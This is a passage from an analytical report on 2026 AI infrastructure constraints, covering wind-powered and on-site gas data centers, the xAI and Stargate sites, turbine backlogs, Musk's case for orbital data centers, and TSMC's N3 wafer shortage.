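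Dorothy 3 would be Soluna's first sizable AI site. *Soluna Holdings* (Prior, 2026) describes an October 2026 agreement under which Applied Digital would supply the capital and own 51 percent, while Soluna would contribute land and power equipment. Soluna's chief executive, John Belizaire, said the deal supported the company's long-held view that "the constraint in AI is energy access, not chips". Soluna's history is evidence against this view, because the company had power at its Texas sites for bitcoin mining and that alone didn't bring in large AI customers.

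The expected tenant, ChronoScale, isn't good evidence of demand either, because Applied Digital, one of the project's owners, would be renting the building to its own subsidiary. ChronoScale is Applied Digital's former cloud business, and Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, reports that Applied Digital received about 97 percent of ChronoScale's shares in a merger in May 2026.

The wind farm's price suggests how little the energy costs next to the chips. Soluna bought the 150 MW Briscoe wind farm, which will supply Dorothy 3, for $53 million in April 2026, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026). At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, 50 MW of finished AI computing would cost about $2.5 billion, or 47 times the farm's price.

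Applied Digital's Ellendale campus is the largest of these projects that already runs AI. The company planned it in 2022 for both cryptocurrency and high-performance computing, Construction Owners reports, but CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has since leased all 400 MW. The first 50 MW entered service in October 2025. Converge Digest's *Applied Digital Brings 75 MW Phase Online* (2026) put the campus at 175 MW by July 2026, and Moadel (2026), in *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online at Polaris Forge*, reported another 75 MW in October. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI among others, so the campus may well run frontier models. Ellendale is remote and North Dakota is windy, but the lease is for "critical" load, meaning computers that need power all the time, including when the wind drops.

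A company that once hosted bitcoin miners would prefer AI because AI customers pay roughly eight times as much rent per gigawatt, although an AI building costs much more to construct. News Dakota puts the CoreWeave lease at about $11 billion over 15 years, or $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt. Soluna expects Kati 1 to earn $17.3 million to $19.6 million a year, or a little over $0.2 billion per gigawatt. In both cases, the landlord provides the site and its power equipment, and the customer brings the computers.

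### What free electricity is worth

A data center drawing a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost $0.44 billion at $50 per megawatt-hour. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of computing for a year costs about $10 billion, and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, used a range of $10 billion to $13 billion. Free electricity would therefore save about 4 percent of the rental cost. If the gigawatt refers to IT capacity and the site draws 1.4 GW, the electricity costs $0.61 billion, and the saving is still only 5 or 6 percent.

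If the free power is available only 60 percent of the time, the owner still saves at most $0.44 billion but loses 40 percent of the rent. The lost rent is $4 billion to $5.2 billion, at least nine times the saving.

The hourly cost of a single chip supports the same conclusion, because electricity is a small part of it. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the full cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50, so electricity accounts for about 10 cents. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 watts at the site for each GPU watt, it needs 1.7 kilowatts, which costs about 9 cents an hour at $50 per megawatt-hour, close to Patel's estimate.

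The other $1.30 pays for the chip, the building and other expenses that continue when the chip is off. If an H100 runs on free power for 60 percent of the hours, its owner has to recover those expenses from fewer hours, so each useful hour costs $2.17. An H100 that runs all the time on ordinary power costs $1.40 an hour.

S&P Global describes Bitcoin miners as extremely sensitive to the price of power and less worried about downtime. Kati 1's expected revenue is only $24 to $27 for each megawatt-hour it could use in a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about twice what the landlord earns, so either the power has to be much cheaper or the miners have to pay for it separately. AI computing, by comparison, earns more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

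### At what cost the result turns

Free intermittent power pays when the electricity saved is worth more than the computing lost. The break-even point follows from this:

value of an hour of computing = electricity cost of that hour ÷ share of hours lost

For an H100 that uses 10 cents of electricity an hour:

| Share of hours with free power | Value of an H100 hour below which free power wins |
|---|---|
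| 60% | $0.25 |
| 80% | $0.50 |
| 90% | $1.00 |
| 95% | $2.00 |

If free power is available 60 percent of the time, it is cheaper than paid power only when the total cost of computing on paid power is below 25 cents. Electricity accounts for 10 cents of that, leaving 15 cents for the chip, the building and everything else, compared with $1.30 today. For a gigawatt, the break-even point is a rental value between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion a year, depending on whether the electricity bill includes cooling and other losses. AI computing would have to become roughly seven to nine times cheaper to reach that range. At the current total cost of $1.40, free power is cheaper only if it is available at least 93 percent of the time.

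Lower chip margins alone wouldn't be enough. Nvidia has recently kept about 75 percent of its revenue as gross profit. If every part of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data center carried that margin, which is a generous assumption, and all the sellers gave it up, the data center would cost $12.5 billion. That is $2.5 billion a year over five years, still well above the turning point. A site would then need free power for 80 to 85 percent of the hours. The lower cost would help a windy site with some backup, but not one that ran on wind alone.

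Old chips look more promising because their owner has already paid for them and only has to consider what they can still earn. According to Patel, if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and $0.70 once Rubin was shipping in large volumes. Even at $0.70, it would need free power for 86 percent of the hours. But new chips were scarce in 2026, so H100 rents rose to as much as $2.40. A shortage makes it costly to leave even three-year-old chips idle, so moving old chips to wind farms makes more sense after a glut.

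These sums assume that the chips could otherwise run all year. A company with a gigawatt of chips in storage and nowhere else to run them, as Microsoft had on a smaller scale in 2025, would gain about $6 billion a year by running them 60 percent of the time. A wind-side site is therefore worth more to a firm that is short of power than to one that is short of chips. If Patel is right that chips had become the tighter limit by 2026, few AI companies had a reason to accept long interruptions that year.

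### Paying for backup

A developer can also keep the cheap power and pay to fill the gaps, using batteries for the short ones. A site drawing 1.4 gigawatts needs 16.8 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through 12 calm hours. If batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour installed, that comes to $3.4 billion. This is a reasonable price if they save most of the $4 billion in rent that the site would otherwise lose each year. The wind farm must also be bigger so that it can charge the batteries while running the computers.

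But some of the gaps last for weeks. ERCOT's wind farms lost 22 times as much power to curtailment in the highest month of 2025 as in the lowest, according to S&P Global, so a site that depends on surplus wind has almost none for part of the year. Storing enough power for two weeks would take 470 gigawatt-hours of storage and cost $94 billion at the same price, nearly twice as much as the computing.

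Gas generators can cover the longer gaps. Patel estimates that efficient gas plants cost $1,500 per kilowatt and thinks AI companies could accept $3,500. Backing up the whole 1.4 GW site would therefore cost $2.1 billion to $4.9 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the computing. But once the generators are there, the wind only saves fuel. If fuel costs $30 per megawatt-hour and wind replaces it for 60 percent of the hours, the saving is about $0.2 billion a year, or 2 percent of the rent, and few companies would choose a site for a saving that small.

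Crusoe's Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle is next to a 265 MW wind farm, but the plans also include 933 MW of gas turbines, 519 MW of diesel generators and an estimated 1 GW of batteries, according to Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) projects about 1 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, although no computers were running in July 2026. Even if the wind farm averages 40 percent of its maximum output, it would supply less than a tenth of what the campus would need at that size.

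Texas law has made backup more important. Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, requires state approval before a user of 75 MW or more can draw directly from a power plant that was already on the grid. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) explains that lawmakers feared losing power that other Texans relied on. In April 2026 the state's utility commission approved an arrangement between Goodnight's wind farm and a 265 MW data center. When ERCOT asks, the data center has 30 minutes to cut its use or switch to backup, and the wind farm must send its full output to the grid.

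Crusoe then asked for less strict terms for a second data center of 260 MW on the same site. It argued that the two together would use about twice what the wind farm could produce, so cutting both off would reduce demand by more than the farm could supply to the grid. Construction Dive reports that the commission refused in July and required the second data center to also be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes. Chris Talley of GridTracker said the arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity", though he called this an untested assumption. A 50 MW site such as Dorothy 3 falls below the law's threshold, at least when counted alone.

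The backup can also cause delays. Two of Goodnight's six buildings are supposed to run only on gas, and the gas plant's air permit was still under review when Texas paused state permits for data center projects in September 2026, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. Epoch AI made its projection before the pause, so those two buildings may open later than it expected.

### Spreading one training run over many sites

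A single wind farm or gas field is usually too small for the largest training runs, so a company would have to link many of them. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Sevilla and Troynikov's October 2025 study for Epoch AI, describes how this could be done for a 10 GW run. The summary mentions a dozen sites, but the worked example links 23 across the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable.

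The method is data parallelism, in which every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. Each site then calculates gradients, which show how to change the model's parameters to reduce the errors on that share. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, update their copies and start the next batch. No site can move on until the exchange is finished, so the network has to be fast.

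The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training it takes about 100 times the computation used for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. The study extrapolates a limit of 1.1 billion tokens per batch from published work on how large a batch can usefully be. At that size, training requires about 1.8 million updates, so each batch can take no more than 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. The study allows the exchange to add 5 percent, or about a quarter of a second.

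Distance takes up little of that time, since light travels around the 4,800 km ring in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes longer because, at 16 bits per parameter, they total about 1.15 million billion bits. This would take 190 milliseconds over the links the study assumes, which carry 6 million billion bits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The whole exchange takes roughly 220 milliseconds. Spreading the run over 23 sites adds at most five days.

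The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is to lay the fiber and $120 million is for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the servers another $150 billion. At roughly $60,000 per kilometer, an extra 1,000 km of fiber to reach a remote site would cost $60 million, which is trivial for a project of this size. The estimate excludes amplifiers, which are expected to cost little. It also includes no cost for interstate cable permits, though getting them is considered difficult.

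The study's results apply much less to stranded wind than they might seem to, because its sites are next to gas plants that stand idle for most of the year and have 300 to 800 MW to spare. Computers there could run almost all the time, stopping only at the grid's peaks, while those at wind sites would stop far more often. If each of 23 sites had power 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 23 would run together for about four minutes a year.

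According to the study, each site's share of a batch can be adjusted, so an operator could handle this by giving more to the sites that have power. But 40 percent of the chips would still be idle on average. The 100-day run would take about 167 days, or the company would have to buy two-thirds more servers to finish on time, at a cost of about $100 billion, more than 200 times the cost of the network. Spreading a run over many sites can get around the shortage of places with several gigawatts to spare, but it doesn't make intermittent power cheaper to use.

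Companies already do some training across multiple sites. Google trained Gemini this way, and Lockwood notes that Nvidia has added support for communication between data centers to its software. Nvidia also tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. These runs were much smaller than a 10 GW run across 23 sites would be.

Some AI work needs less coordination than the run in the study. In reinforcement learning, for example, many copies of a model attempt tasks separately, and only their results have to be combined for the next update. Sites with unreliable power could run those copies without holding up a whole training run. An idle chip there still costs its owner as much as one elsewhere, so these sites are better suited to older chips after a glut than to new ones during a shortage.

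## xAI's Colossus, Stargate Abilene and the move to on-site power

Unlike a wind farm, a generator that burns pipeline gas can run whenever the chips do, and its owner doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, showed in 2024 that a company could power a large AI data center this way. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that every major AI lab and cloud company had adopted some form of on-site power by September 2026. They write for SemiAnalysis, an early backer of on-site power.

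### Colossus

xAI built Colossus 1 in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and installed 100,000 GPUs in about four months. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, explain where the power came from. xAI rented 16 MW gas turbines, small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, so it didn't have to wait for a factory to make them. It also used 34 truck-mounted generators from VoltaGrid, a company that installs piston engines at a customer's site and sells the electricity. By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers.

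Running the chips on generators alone was harder than xAI expected. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and that these oscillations shortened the life of the turbine shafts. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. Colossus 1 has since joined the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Developers call this use of generators bridge power, because they power the site until the utility is ready to supply it. The generators can then serve as backup.

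xAI bought a Memphis warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025. By August 22, SemiAnalysis counted enough chillers there to cool about 200 MW, which had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene. But xAI started with a finished building, and chillers don't prove that computers are running, so on-site power explains only part of the difference.

### The Southaven turbines

The power plant for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Tennessee. Musk says xAI moved there because of permit problems in Tennessee. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, so they normally need an air permit. Mississippi let xAI run "temporary" turbines on trailers for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

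A month later the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued with two environmental law groups, alleging that xAI was running turbines illegally. Cleanview reports that the groups believed there were 33 turbines on the site. The state then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Federal rules exempt portable engines that stay in one place for less than a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that the exemption doesn't cover large turbines. Mississippi had relied on a state rule instead.

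When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. That same month, Anthropic agreed to rent roughly 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. A shutdown could therefore have hurt a customer with no role in the power plant. Colossus 2 was still running in August, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put its IT capacity at 946 MW and projected 1,531 MW by early 2027.

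### Abilene and the other Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. Its first site, at Abilene, has used the grid from the start, though it is often called an off-grid project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to May 2024 and the opening of the first building to September 2025. The site already had a 200 MW substation, which Epoch judged large enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe, the developer, also installed ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW.

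The turbines probably mattered most in the spring of 2026. Epoch estimates that the third and fourth buildings opened in May, bringing the site to 412 MW of IT capacity, or about 600 MW including cooling and losses. The old substation and the turbines could supply 560 MW, nearly enough for all four buildings at their peak. A new 1 GW substation appeared finished by late July. Oracle said in September that its customer had received six of the eight buildings, and Epoch estimates that the last two opened around November 1, bringing the site to 824 MW of IT capacity at a cost of $31.2 billion.

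Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey updated in April, found 0.3 GW in operation out of more than 9 GW planned at seven sites. These figures cover whole sites, including cooling. By November, Abilene alone had reached about 1.2 GW, four times the April total. The table adds later news to the survey.

| Site | Planned size | Main power source | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
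| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | All eight buildings open by Epoch's estimate (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas engines | About to open (September) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site fuel cells, previously turbines | Air permit on hold, pipeline late (September) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants and storage built by SoftBank's SB Energy | First building due by October (April) |
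| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Foundations (April) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Local utility | Foundations (April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid | Some land cleared (April) |

Epoch first put Abilene at 0.6 GW in April, then halved the figure after Oracle posted that only 200 MW of IT capacity was running. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in satellite images since March, so estimates based on those images can include capacity a couple of months before the computers are running. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion that would have taken Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

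In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the IT capacity of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months. Those rates imply that computing per watt improved by about 43 percent a year, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 40 percent for AI hardware.

The largest site has changed several times. Epoch AI's ranking of November 6 put the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first with 1,037 MW. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, perhaps because that page includes newer buildings. Either figure is consistent with Colossus 2 reaching 1,531 MW by early 2027 if the ten-month trend continues. New Carlisle gets its power from a utility, so the grid can still supply one of the world's largest sites if the company asked early enough. Pandey and colleagues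 note that power for the big data centers of 2024 and 2025 was secured in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

### Ways to generate power on site

Utilities prefer combined-cycle plants, in which a gas turbine's hot exhaust boils water to drive a second turbine. These plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, but they are slow to build. Data center developers have mostly bought smaller machines that waste more fuel but arrive sooner. The costs below are from Pandey and colleagues, except for the combined-cycle figure, which is from Dylan Patel. Manufacturers have been raising prices for all of this equipment.

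| Type | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | Hundreds of MW | About $1,500 | 3–4 years, then about 2 years to build |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months, less if used |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months, including up to 10 months to install large ones |
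| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install once delivered |

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to generate electricity on the ground. It can go from cold to full power in five to ten minutes, so it makes a good backup once the site has a grid connection. Piston engines work like car engines, though an 11 MW one can be more than 45 feet long. They run cooler than turbines and need much less of the special alloys that limit turbine production. Fuel cells, mostly from Bloom Energy, turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit little besides carbon dioxide and water, which makes permits easier to get, but their cells wear out in five or six years.

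Solar panels with batteries need neither fuel nor an air permit. Off the grid, however, they may not supply enough current during a short circuit to trip ordinary circuit breakers, and fuel cells have the same problem. A breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, but the electronics of batteries, panels and fuel cells limit it to about twice normal at most. Developers can buy extra equipment to fix this, but nobody has run a gigawatt-scale data center this way. Google's large solar and battery projects stay connected to the grid.

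### The turbine backlog

At the end of 2025 the three makers of large gas turbines, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By September 2026 their first free slots were after 2030. One buyer paid 16 percent above the contract price for someone else's place in the queue, or 46 percent above it with all costs included.

Like the transformer makers, the turbine companies have been slow to expand after past collapses in demand. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, before orders collapsed, and its production fell below 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. It now plans to reach 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Siemens plans to go from about 20 GW to over 30 GW by 2028–30. Blades are another obstacle, because four Western firms cast nearly all of them, for jet engines as well as power plants. These firms are much smaller than their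 customers and less able to survive another drop in demand.

Engine makers are expanding faster. INNIO, which makes the engines for the Shackelford County site, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers in 2025 and 22 a year later. Utilities rarely want piston engines, so AI companies face less competition for them.

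### Musk's case for data centers in orbit

Musk thinks on-site power on Earth will run out as well. He argued this in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe cofounder John Collison. Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, carried the interview, and Patel published a transcript titled *Elon Musk*.

He argued that chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output is nearly flat everywhere except China, so at some point companies won't be able to turn their chips on. He expected this to begin "towards the end of this year" for large clusters, with chips piling up unused.

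Musk then ruled out the usual remedies. Utilities take a year just to study a connection. Private power plants need turbines, which are sold out through 2030 because only three companies cast the blades and vanes. Every other part is available 12 to 18 months sooner. Solar power on the ground needs land, permits and panels, and American tariffs on imported panels are several hundred percent. SpaceX and Tesla are each working toward making 100 GW of solar cells a year, but he said this would take time.

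A solar panel in orbit has no night, clouds or atmosphere to contend with. Musk estimates that it produces about five times as much power as on the ground, and it doesn't need batteries or heavy glass. He concluded that, with cheap launches, space will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, "maybe 30", or between August 2028 and February 2029. He expects SpaceX to launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI annually within five years. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that even 100 GW a year would take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, more than one an hour. Musk replied that SpaceX was preparing for that many. Chips would then become the limit, and he wants to build his own chip plant.

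The first step is the weakest, because electricity output can grow slowly for years without limiting AI if AI uses only a few percent of it. Musk himself said that American plants can produce over 1,000 GW while average use is about 500 GW, so robots could charge at night. A data center could similarly use the grid's spare capacity off-peak and run its own generators at the peak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that flat output is a policy choice that governments can reverse.

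### Patel's replies

A few weeks later, Dylan Patel accepted that the turbines Musk wanted were sold out past 2030 but said this didn't matter much because "there are so many other ways to make energy." He expects engines, aeroderivatives, fuel cells and solar with batteries to supply tens of gigawatts each by the end of the decade. Engine orders since then support that part of his forecast, though ordering engines is only an early step toward a working power plant. He also thinks getting permits is much easier in rural Texas or Wyoming than in Memphis, and easier than sending anything into space.

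Patel's second objection is that chips fail. About 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs need attention after installation. Sometimes a technician just plugs one back in, but others go back to the manufacturer. Musk answered that SpaceX could find the faulty chips by running them on the ground first. Patel replied that testing the chips, taking the system apart, launching it and starting it again might take an extra six months, or 10 percent of a five-year working life. Those months would also be the most valuable, because the chips are newest then and computing is scarce.

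That delay alone cancels most of the benefit. Dwarkesh Patel put energy at 10 to 15 percent of a data center's total cost, and the previous section's estimates for an H100 are lower still. If free sunlight saves that much and the delay wastes 10 percent, little or nothing is left to pay for the rocket, the satellite or the radiators.

Large models also run across many racks that exchange data constantly. Starlink satellites communicate at 100 gigabits a second, less than a single modern GPU can send to its neighbors, and a rack holds 72 GPUs. Better lasers could narrow the gap, but they would cost more than the mass-produced optical parts used on the ground, and those parts already fail more often than GPUs. Patel expects orbital data centers to make sense once chips are plentiful and land and power are scarce, but not this decade.

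Events in 2026 have favored Patel so far. In October, TSMC described unmet demand, which would be unlikely if chips were piling up. In November, SpaceX confirmed plans for a data center campus in Arizona that would draw up to 6 GW, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, and it is adding two more sites in Southaven. SpaceX could build both on Earth and in orbit, but 6 GW is a large investment on Earth if the company's owner expects data centers there to be uncompetitive by early 2029.

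### Outages, permits and pipelines

In July 2026, Axios reported growing doubts about off-grid data centers. A small one in Virginia had lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and switched to diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was making the air unhealthy. Neighbors complained of burning lungs and noise. Abilene had reportedly gone offline for days at a time, but its outages are weaker evidence against on-site generation because it also has grid power and the reported causes included cooling equipment.

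Energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that on-site power was "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that many of the planned gigawatts would never be built. Christian Okoye of the risk analysis firm Occam Edge compared them to the fiber-optic cable left unused after the dotcom boom. Cleanview had counted 59 data centers, totaling about 90 GW, that planned to generate some of their own power, while Occam Edge found only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 GW, that would mainly depend on doing so.

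Holbrook and colleagues answered their critics in September with a count of binding equipment orders, which totaled 75 GW, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They expected on-site generators to be powering about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of the year. They also conceded some of the critics' points, including frequent talk of reliability problems and a shortage of workers. Permits can also make a project look more real than it is. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its air permit in less than a month for a $900 fee, but the permit did not show whether the plant had a customer or a gas supply.

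Developers have responded mainly by changing their equipment. Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, was supposed to run on turbines. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a full federal review, and even a plant with a low emission rate reaches that limit at about 260 MW if it runs constantly. The developer split the project into two plants and offered to cap one at 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides. State regulators said they couldn't enforce such a narrow margin, so the developer lowered the cap to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 92 percent less.

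The switch hasn't got the site running, because a faster generator doesn't help without fuel and a permit. New Mexico's top land official rejected the site's gas pipeline in July, and the state's supreme court suspended proceedings on the new air permit in August. The pipeline company now aims to deliver gas in February 2027, but Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May, with full power in mid-2028.

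### What on-site power costs and how much it adds

An off-grid site needs spare generators because it has no grid to fall back on. To supply 200 MW, an operator might buy 26 engines of 11 MW each, run 23 at about 80 percent and keep three spare to cover for engines under repair. The Shackelford County site has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, and most of the extra 0.9 GW covers cooling on the hottest days. Musk makes similar allowances for Colossus, adding 40 percent for cooling and another 20 to 25 percent for maintenance. A gigawatt of IT capacity therefore needs about 1.7 GW of generators, much as it does on the grid.

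At $1,500 per kilowatt those generators cost $2.6 billion, and at Patel's upper limit of $3,500 they cost $6 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a typical plant costs about $5 billion. The $3.4 billion difference between the low and high figures equals roughly four months of rent at $10 billion a year. Opening a site four months sooner would therefore cover the extra cost of the most expensive generators, provided the owner has chips to put in it. Fuel and maintenance also usually make the electricity more expensive than the grid's.

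Matching the grid's reliability costs more. The American grid delivers power 99.93 percent of the time on average, so it is down for about six hours a year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) report in *US Grid Constraints* that many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99 percent and have no backup generators. Losing 1 percent of a year's computing costs $100 million per gigawatt at Patel's rental price, while a set of backup generators costs about $1 billion, so going without them is sensible at that rental price. But Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt serving paying users can bring in $100 billion a year, in which case the same lost hours would cost $1 billion. An operator that starts with training and later serves customers may therefore want to add backup generators.

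On-site power removed the grid as xAI's bottleneck within months, but it required many batteries and led to a lawsuit. It had added little capacity across the United States by the end of 2026. The 3 GW running on site amounts to at most 15 percent of the roughly 20 GW of IT capacity that Patel expected the country to add that year, so the grid still powered most new data centers. The 75 GW of orders could support about 44 GW of IT capacity if all of it gets built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply more than half of new American data centers from 2028, when they estimate the grid's spare capacity will have run out. This is most likely to happen in Texas, where permits are quicker and developers can build their own pipelines.

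## The 2026 shortage of advanced wafers and memory

More generators add computing capacity only if their owner has chips to run, and in 2026 many buyers couldn't get enough. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the big cloud companies would have spent even more on computing if the world's plants could make enough advanced processors and memory. SemiAnalysis, which they write for, had asked every small GPU cloud it knew for a spare cluster and found none available.

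According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, an analyst on TSMC's January earnings call asked whether power would limit AI. TSMC's managers replied that the main bottleneck was the company's own wafer supply, because the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier. Investors like to hear that demand exceeds supply, but the answer also gave TSMC's customers a reason to try its rivals.

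### Why the main AI chips moved to N3 together

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. The first version produced too many faulty chips and cost too much for the improvement it offered. A later version needed fewer EUV steps and was cheaper, and by 2026 AI chip designers were ready to move from the older 5-nanometer family to N3. The next process, N2, entered volume production only at the end of 2025, and Patel said in March that it was so far suitable only for phone chips. N3 was therefore the newest process most AI designers could use.

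| Designer | Chips on N3 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | Production growing, though the older Blackwell still ships more |
| Google | TPU v7, then v8 | v7 in production since 2025, with a large increase in 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers early in the year, most output in the second half |
| AMD | MI350, parts of MI400 | MI350 already on N3, while MI400's computing dies use N2 |
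| Meta | MTIA | Much smaller volumes |

Other parts of the server also moved to N3, including the newest network switches, some of the chips that drive optical cables, and Nvidia's Vera processor, which manages the GPUs.

TSMC hadn't prepared for all of this demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. It also couldn't just buy more machines, because they have to be installed in cleanrooms and its cleanrooms were full. Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years.

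TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned size. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would make an exception and build new plants for N3, its 3-nanometer process (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). None of those plants would produce wafers before 2027, so in the meantime TSMC converted 5-nanometer tools to N3 and shared work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines.

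These measures seem to have helped a good deal. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25 percent in the first quarter to 33 percent in the third, while the company's total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. N3 revenue therefore grew by roughly 70 percent in two quarters, although higher prices may account for some of that. Customers still wanted more wafers than TSMC could make.

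### Who gets the wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, counting the main AI chips, the processors that manage them and networking. Both figures come from a model that SemiAnalysis, a private firm, sells to clients, and TSMC doesn't publish the numbers needed to check them. Some of the increase would happen even without a shortage, because phone makers had already planned to move their best chips to N2.

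Nvidia gets most of AI's share. Dwarkesh Patel, citing SemiAnalysis, said in the March interview that Nvidia would have over 70 percent of N3 capacity by 2027. If both estimates are right, Google, Amazon, AMD and other makers of AI hardware would share at most 16 percent of that capacity.

Phones are the most obvious source of extra wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that phone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5 percent of them to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. Moving a quarter would yield about 700,000, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips instead. At Patel's figure of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, a quarter of the phone wafers is enough for about 2 GW of Rubin servers, a tenth of what he expected the United States to add in 2026. Moving that many would raise AI's supply of N3 wafers by a sixth at most.

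TSMC's accounts suggest that by September it was mainly giving AI companies new capacity rather than capacity previously used for phone chips. Revenue from phone chips fell from 26 to 21 percent of the company's total between the first and third quarters, but rose slightly in dollars, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Some phone chips had moved to N2, however, so phone makers may have bought fewer N3 wafers even as they spent more.

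SemiAnalysis describes TSMC as a "kingmaker" that favors AI companies over phone makers. TSMC denies playing favorites. Patel, however, says TSMC would rather allocate wafers to ordinary server processors than to AI chips, because it has less trust in AI chip sales. He thinks Amazon, which makes both, gets wafers more easily for its Graviton server processor than for its Trainium AI chip. He says Nvidia is an exception mainly because it committed early.

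Google was late to secure enough TSMC wafers for its TPUs. Over six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, it raised its TPU orders several times, largely because it had agreed to sell chips to Anthropic, and it had to explain the sudden increase to TSMC. Demand for Google's own models then jumped, but TSMC had little capacity left when Google asked for more. Google filled some of its data centers with Nvidia GPUs instead, so some of the wafers it couldn't get still reached its data centers as Nvidia chips. TSMC's N3 process was therefore a tighter bottleneck for Google's chip program in 2026 than for Nvidia.

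### Why more wafers wouldn't be enough

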